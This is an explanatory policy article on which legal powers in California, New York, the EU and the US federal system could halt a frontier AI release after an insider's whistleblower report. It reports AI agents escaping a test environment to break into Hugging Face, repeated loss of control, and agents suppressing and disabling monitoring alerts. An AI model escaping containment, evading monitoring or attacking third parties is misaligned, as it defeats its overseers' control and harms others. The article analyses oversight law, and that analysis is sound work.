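# Legal powers to halt or delay a frontier AI deployment after an insider report

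## What does it take, legally, to stop an AI model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, trained with a very large amount of computing power. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Few companies build such models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and before a release their staff know far more about a model than outsiders do.

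In an insider report, a current or former employee or contractor who believes that a model is dangerous tells an authority, such as a state attorney general, a US federal agency or the European Commission. The authority can then use only the powers that legislators have given it, often to deal with quite different problems. The strongest measure it could obtain is a halt, meaning any binding order that stops or delays a model's training, its use inside the company, its release or its continued availability.

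Governments had reason to examine those powers closely in 2026. Frontier models carried out unauthorized cyberattacks that year, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) recounts. In September, six technology chief executives signed a voluntary accord on AI with President Trump. Several bills were circulating in Congress by early December, but there was no consensus on which of their ideas could become law.

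### No licence before release

An aircraft manufacturer cannot put a new airliner design into service until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified it, and a drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the US until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. Frontier AI models need no such approval in the US or the EU, so a developer can release one unless an authority acts to stop it.

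The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before the models went to other trusted partners. A clause rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". California requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, but nobody has to approve the report. In the EU, the developer of a model with systemic risk (the AI Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models) must take steps to make it safe and secure and must notify the Commission while developing it, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, but the notification is not an application for permission.

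A real licensing regime would probably need a new statute, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024). Congress has not passed one since. The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November 2026, would come close to creating such a regime. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model before its first release. The review would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Even a statute might not settle the matter, as *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of approval rules for AI releases, expects challenges under the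 First and Fourteenth Amendments and administrative law.

The US has no licensing law for AI models, so the government would need some other legal power to act against a developer that refused its request to delay a release. Some observers still think the US has licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* bases this claim on two events of June 2026: the Commerce Department's export-control order against two Anthropic models, and OpenAI's decision two weeks later to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The broad launch did not happen until July, when the administration reportedly gave its approval. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government had asked for the delay, so the claim is hard to dismiss as a description of how companies now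 behave. But the Center itself stresses that Congress never gave the administration explicit authority over releases.

### A power, a trigger and evidence

An authority that has no licence to withhold must build a case for halting a deployment. It needs a power, meaning a legal provision that allows that particular body to give or seek that particular order. Powers are narrower than they look. Under SB 53, for example, only the California Attorney General can sue for the penalties the statute creates, so a report to another state agency cannot lead to those penalties unless it reaches the Attorney General.

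Legally stopping a model also requires a trigger, a fact that makes the power usable, such as a broken duty, an export, or a first sale in the EU. This is the harder requirement to meet, because danger alone often does not count. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out that no existing US law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. A company could fully follow its published safety procedures, release a model that its own engineers fear, and still commit no breach of a frontier-AI statute that an authority could act on.

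A legislature could make danger itself the legal ground for stopping a model. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that does this but sets a high threshold. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

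Stopping a model also takes evidence, and this is where an insider can make the most difference. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, notes that frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise. California's approach is to let them design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims. A government that depends on company disclosures will struggle to prove one false, but an employee with test results or internal messages may be able to help.

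### The range of orders

The orders below run roughly from weakest to strongest. An injunction is hard to rank because a judge can use one to require almost anything, from a small fix to a complete stop.

| Order | Who issues it | Before or after harm | If the company disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | An agency or attorney general; in the EU, the Commission | Either | US: the authority asks a court to enforce the demand. EU: a fine |
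| Civil penalty | US: usually a court, after an authority sues. EU: the Commission, as a fine | After a violation, even if nobody has come to harm | The authority collects the money as it would another debt |
| Mandated mitigation | A court; in the EU, the Commission | Either | US: contempt of court. EU: a fine |
| Temporary injunction | A court | Usually before harm, or before more of it | Contempt of court |
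| Permanent injunction | A court, at the end of a case | After a finding of violation, to prevent a repeat | Contempt of court |
| Restriction | The Commission; in the US, a court or an agency with a specific power | Either | EU: a fine. US: contempt, or penalties under the statute in use |
| Withdrawal | The Commission; a US court could reach the same result by injunction | After release, but possibly before harm | EU: a fine. US: contempt |
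| Recall | The Commission; a US court could try to reach the same result by injunction | After release, but possibly before harm | EU: a fine. US: contempt |

A case usually begins with a demand for information, which does not stop the model from running. In the EU, the European Commission's *Article 91* requires the demand to state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes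 an open letter urging European leaders to go further if the answers justify it, with measures ranging from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

A civil penalty is money that a court orders a company to pay for a past violation. The company can pay and keep its model running, so the size of the penalty matters. SB 53 caps it at $1 million per violation and applies it to large frontier developers, those with group revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. For a company at that threshold, one maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue, although several violations would add up. EU fines can be larger, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but they don't stop a model from running either.

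Mandated mitigation requires the developer to make the model safer while it stays in use, for example by adding safeguards or limiting access to its most dangerous functions. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request such measures after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The Commission can fine a company that does not comply with the request. If the company offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

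An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A temporary injunction applies while the case is pending. In deciding whether to grant one, a judge typically considers how likely the authority is to win and whether the harm could be undone later. In an emergency, a court can act within days. A court can issue a permanent injunction once it has found a violation, which may take years. A company that defies either kind is in contempt of court, and the judge can impose fines that grow every day or, in extreme cases, jail the people responsible.

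Restriction, withdrawal and recall, all named in Article 93, come from product-safety law. A restriction limits who can get the model or on what terms. Withdrawal keeps it from reaching new users, and recall applies to the copies or access that existing users have.

It matters a great deal in practice whether an agency can issue an order itself or must first persuade a judge. An agency with its own power can act as soon as it decides to, and the company must then go to court to undo the order. If only a court can act, the model stays available until the judge rules. Proposals in Congress differ on this point. Reuters reports that Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington for a suspension. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill still in committee in late November, would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown,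 with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Because the total penalty grows each day, a company would have less reason to pay it and keep the model running.

### The stages at which a model can be stopped

During training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A halt at this stage leaves the model unfinished. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have safety protocols and a means of full shutdown in place before training began. The legislature left both requirements out of SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

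Internal use begins when the developer starts using the model for its own research, coding or testing. This can happen well before a release, or without one. Deployment means making the model available to third parties. SB 53 excludes access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so giving an unreleased model to an outside safety tester is not deployment. The similar event in EU law is placing on the market, which the European Commission explains as the first making available of a model in the Union. Continued availability is the months or years afterward in which people keep using the model.

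The reach of an order at this last stage depends on how the developer distributed the model. A draft statute by policy analyst Dean W. Ball distinguishes hosted models, which people use through an app or a programming interface, from models whose weights anyone can download. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, so every user loses access at once if the developer stops serving it.

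Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run the model on their own hardware, alter it or pass it on without further contact with the developer. A court can make the company take down its download page, but it cannot find every copy. Many of the people holding copies will live outside its jurisdiction, and some will have posted the files elsewhere. A recall of open weights is therefore close to useless even when the company obeys in full, and a warning that arrives a day after release is too late to stop the model. Because developers cannot switch off copies they do not control, the same difficulty helps to explain why critics of SB 1047 called its shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

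The most important questions about any authority that receives an insider's report are whether it can stop a release and whether it can stop internal use. An authority that can stop a release may not be able to stop internal use, because many legal triggers depend on the model reaching someone outside the company. The AI Kill Switch Act illustrates this gap. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach began inside an internal test of an unreleased model, but the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast. As worded, the bill would probably not have covered the breach.

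## What does an insider's report legally set in motion?

In California, New York, the EU and the US federal system, an insider's report gives an authority information and may give the person who supplied it some protection against retaliation. The report does not itself stop a model. An official must still decide to investigate, and the whistleblower laws set no deadline for that decision.

### Who can report what in California

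SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to California's Labor Code. An older provision, section 1102.5, already protects employees in every industry who report law-breaking. Whether an AI employee can safely make a particular report depends on how the two protections differ.

| | SB 53 (section 1107.1) | Older law (section 1102.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | "Covered employees": those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | All employees |
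| Recipients outside the company | The Attorney General or a federal authority | Any government or law enforcement agency |
| Recipients inside the company | A person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem | A person with authority over the employee, or another employee who can investigate or correct the problem |
| What the employee may report | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of law |

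Nobody yet knows how many people count as covered employees. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes a narrow reading that includes only a developer's safety team, or even just the part of it that works on catastrophic risks. On a broad reading, the term also includes anyone who works on information security, because one kind of critical safety incident is unauthorized access to a model's weights. A court may have to choose between the two readings.

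SB 53 lists a "federal authority" among the recipients of reports but does not define the term, and both LawAI and Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, doubt that it clearly includes members of Congress. Luskin also finds it unclear whether "Attorney General", another listed recipient, means California's or the federal one, though this matters little because the US Attorney General would be a federal authority anyway. SB 53 does not expressly protect an employee who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent.

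For a report of danger, the threshold is high. According to the text of the act in AGORA, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
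- carry out a cyberattack, or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

LawAI points out that an employee who fears that criminals will direct the model in a huge cyberattack therefore falls outside the definition. But the employee does not have to prove that a catastrophe will happen. The test is "reasonable cause to believe", which LawAI considers friendly to whistleblowers.

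A report that the developer has violated SB 53 does not need to meet the casualty or damage threshold. The violation could be a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk, or a large developer's failure to follow its frontier AI framework, the published protocols for managing such risks.

### What the Attorney General can do with a report

Suppose a safety engineer tells the California Attorney General that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. SB 53 may protect the engineer, but the danger may not involve a breach of the act. LawAI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a legal violation. If the engineer instead reports that the company's framework promised an outside biosecurity test before release and that managers cancelled it, the Attorney General has a possible violation to investigate and could sue for a civil penalty.

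The act sets few rules for handling a covered employee's report. The Attorney General may send it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The report is exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymized, aggregated information about these reports every year. None of these provisions requires the Attorney General to investigate the report or reply to the employee.

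Employees can also call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes as a line for people with information about possible violations of state or federal law. The Attorney General's office refers calls to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation.

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) to accept reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. Section 1107.1 protects reports made to certain recipients, but it does not name OES as one of them.

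Section 1102.5 fills part of this gap. Because OES is a government agency, the section protects any employee who reports to it what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law by the developer. But an incident is not always a violation. A developer normally has 15 days to report an incident, so an employee who tells OES about one on the third day may not be disclosing any breach of the law. A covered employee with a warning about catastrophic danger would be safer sending it to the Attorney General, who may then pass it to OES.

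The company itself is the recipient best able to stop a release immediately. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports and to give the person who reported monthly updates. The company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with those accused in the report. Officers and directors can delay a release at any time, but these provisions don't require them to, and a quarterly briefing could come after the model is public.

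### The injunction in SB 53 protects the employee

Section 1107.1(h) allows a covered employee to ask a California superior court for a temporary or preliminary injunction. The court considers the company's treatment of the employee, because the section prohibits retaliation and contracts or policies that prevent protected disclosures. A judge could, for example, order the company to stop enforcing a gag clause or to reinstate a fired employee, but could not use this provision to delay the release that the employee had warned about.

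This remedy for retaliation is unusually strong. To get the order, the employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from coming forward. The order stays in force while the company appeals. At trial, once the employee shows that the report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway.

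The fine for retaliation is much weaker. According to LawAI, it is up to $10,000 per violation, which would do little to deter a large frontier developer. A lawsuit by the employee is probably a stronger deterrent, although Luskin criticizes the act for not specifying remedies such as back pay and compensatory damages.

### The dispute over the late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected many more people than the law that passed. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), a San Francisco Public Press investigation, found that those drafts covered all employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited the new protections to employees in critical safety roles. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also listed the removal of contractors among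 the changes.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a co-sponsor of the bill, told the newspaper that companies worried about their trade secrets and about being dragged into public disputes. He thought protecting too many people would have made it more likely that some would use the law unfairly against their employers. Critics pointed out that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways cover contractors and protect people who report safety hazards even when no one has broken a law.

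The investigation's comparison table wrongly lists SB 53 as offering no protection before harm occurs. Section 1107.1 explicitly protects reports of a danger that has not yet caused harm. The error may come from the definition of a critical safety incident, which usually requires harm. That definition helps determine who counts as a covered employee but does not limit what a covered employee may report.

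As defenders of the final text can point out, section 1102.5 still covers employees outside the safety team who see the company break the law, and SB 53 preserves those rights. The section does not help those who see a grave danger but no violation, though Luskin notes that California courts may still allow a lawsuit over a firing that violates public policy.

Contractors have the weakest position, since neither section covers them. This is a serious omission because developers often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. A long-term, full-time contractor might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but few people would want to rely on that when deciding whether to report.

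### The EU protects more people

The AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025 for reports about general-purpose AI models. People can use it anonymously, and officials can send follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

Legal protection came later, on 2 August 2026, when Article 87 of the AI Act extended the Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 EU law against retaliation, to reports of AI Act infringements. The Directive covers current staff, former employees, contractors and shareholders. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and they can report breaches that have happened or are very likely to happen.

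The Directive, like California's section 1102.5, protects reports about breaches of law. This limit excludes fewer warnings in the EU, because the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks. An insider who reports that a company has done too little about a dangerous model is therefore reporting a possible infringement. However, the Directive works through the national laws of the member states. An engineer in San Francisco could use the AI Office's reporting tool but might get little help from European law if the company fired them.

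A tip through the tool does not open formal proceedings, but the AI Office could use it to write a more precise request for information and, if the answers were inadequate, to justify a formal evaluation of the model. If the information reached the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the Office, it could also support a formal alert about a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission would still have to decide whether to act on the alert.

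### New York and the federal bill

On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged workers who know of dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development to report it to the state, according to Gurrieri (2026), in *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*. Workers can report through a confidential online portal.

James's invitation is broader than the laws she can enforce. A summary on Mondaq lists New York's SHIELD Act, which covers data security, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorized access to computers. The state's frontier-AI law, the RAISE Act, will not require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents until 1 January 2027. On 17 November, James created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, and she was still seeking lawyers for it later that month, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's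 New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). Until January 2027, a tip about a dangerous model will be most useful if it also points to a problem such as a data breach or unauthorized access.

New York's whistleblower protection is better suited to early warnings than California's. New York relies on its general whistleblower law, which protects workers who reasonably believe they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", according to the San Francisco Public Press. LawAI adds that New York covers contractors and that a risk to a single person can be enough.

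Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, security vulnerabilities that might allow the theft of AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Unlike SB 53, it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

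Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a shortcut that any senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. If it became law, it would protect the people who report but would not give any agency a new power to halt a model.

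### From a tip to usable evidence

The standard for starting an investigation is fairly low. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court said that an agency may investigate merely because it suspects a violation. A subpoena, an official demand for documents or testimony, must concern something the authority is entitled to investigate, be limited to relevant material and be reasonably definite. A useful tip therefore identifies the possible violation and where investigators can find evidence of it. It might include the name and date of a test, the people who saw the result and the internal system that holds it.

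Two state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in 2026 after the Hugging Face breach, which was already public. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026), and California's served one on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* shows how specific such a demand can be. Alabama defined the incident by citing OpenAI's blog post and Hugging Face's technical report, then asked for anything about the use of ExploitGym, the evaluation software, on any OpenAI model. An insider could have named tests that neither company had mentioned publicly. Alabama also sought the names of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern. Those names could lead investigators to witnesses, but could also expose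 employees who never chose to contact the state.

Stopping a model through a US court takes stronger evidence, usually including a statement of what a witness knows first-hand, signed under penalty of perjury. A good statement would describe a particular test the witness ran, what the model did, who received the result and when the company plans to release the model. A general claim such as "Everyone on the team thinks this model is dangerous" would carry little weight. The witness can also attach internal documents and explain what they are.

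An anonymous tip is not enough by itself, so officials would need to subpoena the records or find a named person willing to testify. A judge can keep a witness's name out of public files, but the company will often need to know it to respond to the evidence.

Handing over internal documents carries its own legal risk. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover unauthorized access to files, and it may not cover someone who reports a danger without suspecting a violation.

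## Can the California Attorney General stop a release under SB 53?

Nobody in California, including the Attorney General, can use SB 53 to delay, suspend or forbid a release. The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for a civil penalty if it violates the act, and a company might choose to wait rather than face a lawsuit. If it goes ahead anyway, the state's only remedy under SB 53 is to seek that penalty afterward.

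### Four violations and one remedy

The enforcement provision is only two sentences long. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer is liable for a civil penalty if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a document that the act requires, or produces one that does not comply;
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk or its compliance with its frontier AI framework;
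- fails to report a critical safety incident as the act requires;
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for each one. OpenAI's finance chief put the company's annualized revenue at more than $20 billion in 2025, and at $20 billion a year, $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue.

A company could owe more for several violations, but the provision has no rule for counting them, and no court has settled the question. Suppose a company commits in its framework to three safety tests before every release, then skips all three for two models. The Attorney General could claim six violations and ask for $6 million. The company might answer that it made one bad decision and so committed one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million.

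The rule against misleading statements exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An insider could be especially useful in showing that this exception does not apply. If a company announces that its model cannot help make a biological weapon, but an employee has a memo in which managers discuss a test that found the opposite, the company will struggle to show good faith.

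The penalty in section 22757.15 applies only to large frontier developers, although every developer of a frontier model must publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The revenue test for a large developer uses the preceding calendar year, so a start-up that spent its investors' money on an enormous training run but had little revenue that year could ignore all three duties without owing the penalty.

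### A safety report on release day

A developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying each new frontier model or substantially modified version, according to the statute's text in AGORA. The Attorney General therefore gets no advance copy and no waiting period to read it.

Much of the required content is basic, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years. An employee who knows what was redacted could tell investigators which record to demand.

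Alarming results do not make a report unlawful. A developer could disclose that its model gave testers real help with a dangerous pathogen, explain that it added a filter, and release the model the same day. If its framework allows the release and the report is accurate, the developer has complied with SB 53.

Other officials have no say over a release either. The state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) collects incident reports and summaries of risk assessments, and the Department of Technology recommends updates to the act's definitions.

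A court probably wouldn't read a power to stop releases into SB 53, even though the act's closing provisions tell courts to interpret it liberally. The legislature authorized injunctions in the part that protects employees from retaliation but not in the part on developers' safety duties, and a judge would probably treat that difference as deliberate. The Attorney General has a better route under California's general laws on business conduct and public nuisance. Another closing provision preserves remedies under existing law, so the Attorney General could still ask for an injunction under those laws.

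### The company writes the rule

The duty to comply with a frontier AI framework is the strongest part of SB 53 for anyone worried about a release. It turns a company's published safety promises into legal obligations. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company:

- sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- chooses safeguards once it has assessed a model against those thresholds;
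- reviews the safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- uses outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.

If a company's framework commits it to not releasing a model above a certain threshold until particular safeguards are in place, releasing the model without them breaks California law. The Attorney General can enforce this self-imposed ban only with a penalty.

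The Attorney General's power is limited because the company decides what to promise. The act requires the company to describe its approach to each subject but sets no minimum standard. A framework could commit the company to an outside biosecurity test before every release, or merely to outside tests "where appropriate". Only the first promise is easy to break, so SB 53 gives company lawyers a reason to prefer the second. A study of the act by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing it. More detail would give the Attorney General more to enforce.

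A framework can also permit a company to lower its own standards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that used such a clause properly would still be following its framework.

The company can also rewrite its framework. When it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the Attorney General has no power to reject the justification. A court may have to decide whether a company can weaken a rule on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the change four weeks later. The company could point to the 30 days. The Attorney General could reply that the act requires a company to comply with the framework it has published, so the old version binds it until the new one appears. He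 could add that leaving an abandoned promise on a website misleads the public. I find the Attorney General's reading more persuasive, since the other would make the duty to comply almost meaningless, but the text does not rule out either.

Timing makes even a precise promise harder to enforce before release. If a framework requires a test before release, the company breaks that promise only when it releases the model without the test, even if managers cancelled the test earlier. An employee who warns the Attorney General a week before release may therefore be reporting a violation that has not happened yet.

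The Attorney General can still use the warning to negotiate. He could write to the company, quote its framework and ask it to postpone the release. If the company agrees and a judge enters the agreement as a judgment, breaking it becomes contempt of court. The delay would then be legally binding, but only because the company consented to it.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over a framework came about six weeks after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the act by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that a violation could cost the company millions of dollars and that the case might become the first test of the law. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

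OpenAI had treated the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception or sabotage. OpenAI held that the framework required them only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods.

It is hard to predict which side unclear wording would help in court, because judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it but are also reluctant to penalize someone for breaking an unclear rule. No public enforcement action under SB 53 appears to have followed the complaint, and the Midas Project could not sue for the penalty. Even if a case had succeeded, the model would have stayed on sale.

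### What SB 1047 would have allowed

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have created a power to stop releases. Its final text let the Attorney General seek "injunctive or declaratory relief." A court could have used an injunction to enforce the bill's ban on making a covered model available to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

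Under SB 1047, an engineer's evidence that a model was unreasonably dangerous would have supported a request for an injunction before release, even if the company's own safety document allowed the release.

The penalties were larger too. For a violation that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have imposed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model with $200 million of computing costs, the maximum would have been $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for the next. SB 53 caps both at $1 million.

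The Attorney General could at least have asked a court to block a release, though the power would have been difficult to use. A judge would have had to decide, perhaps within days, what counts as an unreasonable risk from a technology whose own developers disagree about its dangers. The judge might well have refused to block a release on one employee's word against a company's full safety assessment.

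After the veto, Newsom convened experts to design a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The law that followed is mainly about disclosure.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first major test of California's powers arose from model testing, not a release. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models in an environment it believed was isolated from the internet. One of them was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Agents running on the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

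The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office. California alleges that OpenAI had left out or removed safeguards it builds into its public models and had missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks. By its own account, OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

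SB 53 required OpenAI to report the event to the state only if it was a critical safety incident, and the act defines four kinds.

| Kind of critical safety incident | What happened at Hugging Face | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | Agents broke into a platform that hosts models, but there are no reports of injuries | No |
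| Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk | Agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction, but there are no reports of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Probably not |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there are no reports of injuries | No |
| Use of deception by a frontier model against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents escaped OpenAI's controls during a hacking test | Possibly |

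The second kind is harder to rule out than it looks, because an autonomous cyberattack is the sort of conduct the act associates with catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could argue that the risk began to materialize at Hugging Face and that any resulting harm counts. The more natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materializes only when casualties or damage exceed the act's thresholds. *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic* (Cheng, 2026) reported that the attack did no serious damage. A fall in Hugging Face's market value would not help the state either, because the act excludes lost equity value from property damage.

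Deception is the state's best argument, since that part of the definition does not require that anyone was harmed. The exception for tests may not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive it. But escaping from a test environment is not necessarily deceptive, so the Attorney General would need evidence that the agents hid their activity or misled OpenAI's monitoring, and that this revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

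A later disclosure fits the definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. If the agents did this by deceiving OpenAI outside a test, whether the incident meets the definition would depend mainly on how much it increased catastrophic risk.

If either event qualified, OpenAI had 15 days from discovery to report it to OES. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police. The public cannot easily check whether OpenAI filed a report, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law. Failing to report would expose OpenAI to a penalty of up to $1 million, but not to an order to stop the tests.

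SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack either. Its ban on using dangerous models exempted training and reasonable evaluation, so California would have had to argue that OpenAI's test was unreasonable or that the company had broken one of the bill's other safety duties.

### From subpoena to lawsuit

Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026. A subpoena at the end of that month went beyond Hugging Face to cover other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models. In announcing it, the Attorney General's Office asked anyone with information about similar incidents to come forward. Bonta also said developers have a legal responsibility to prevent cyberattacks during testing as well as after release. The announcement did not mention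 SB 53.

California alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI did tell the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with the state and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found.

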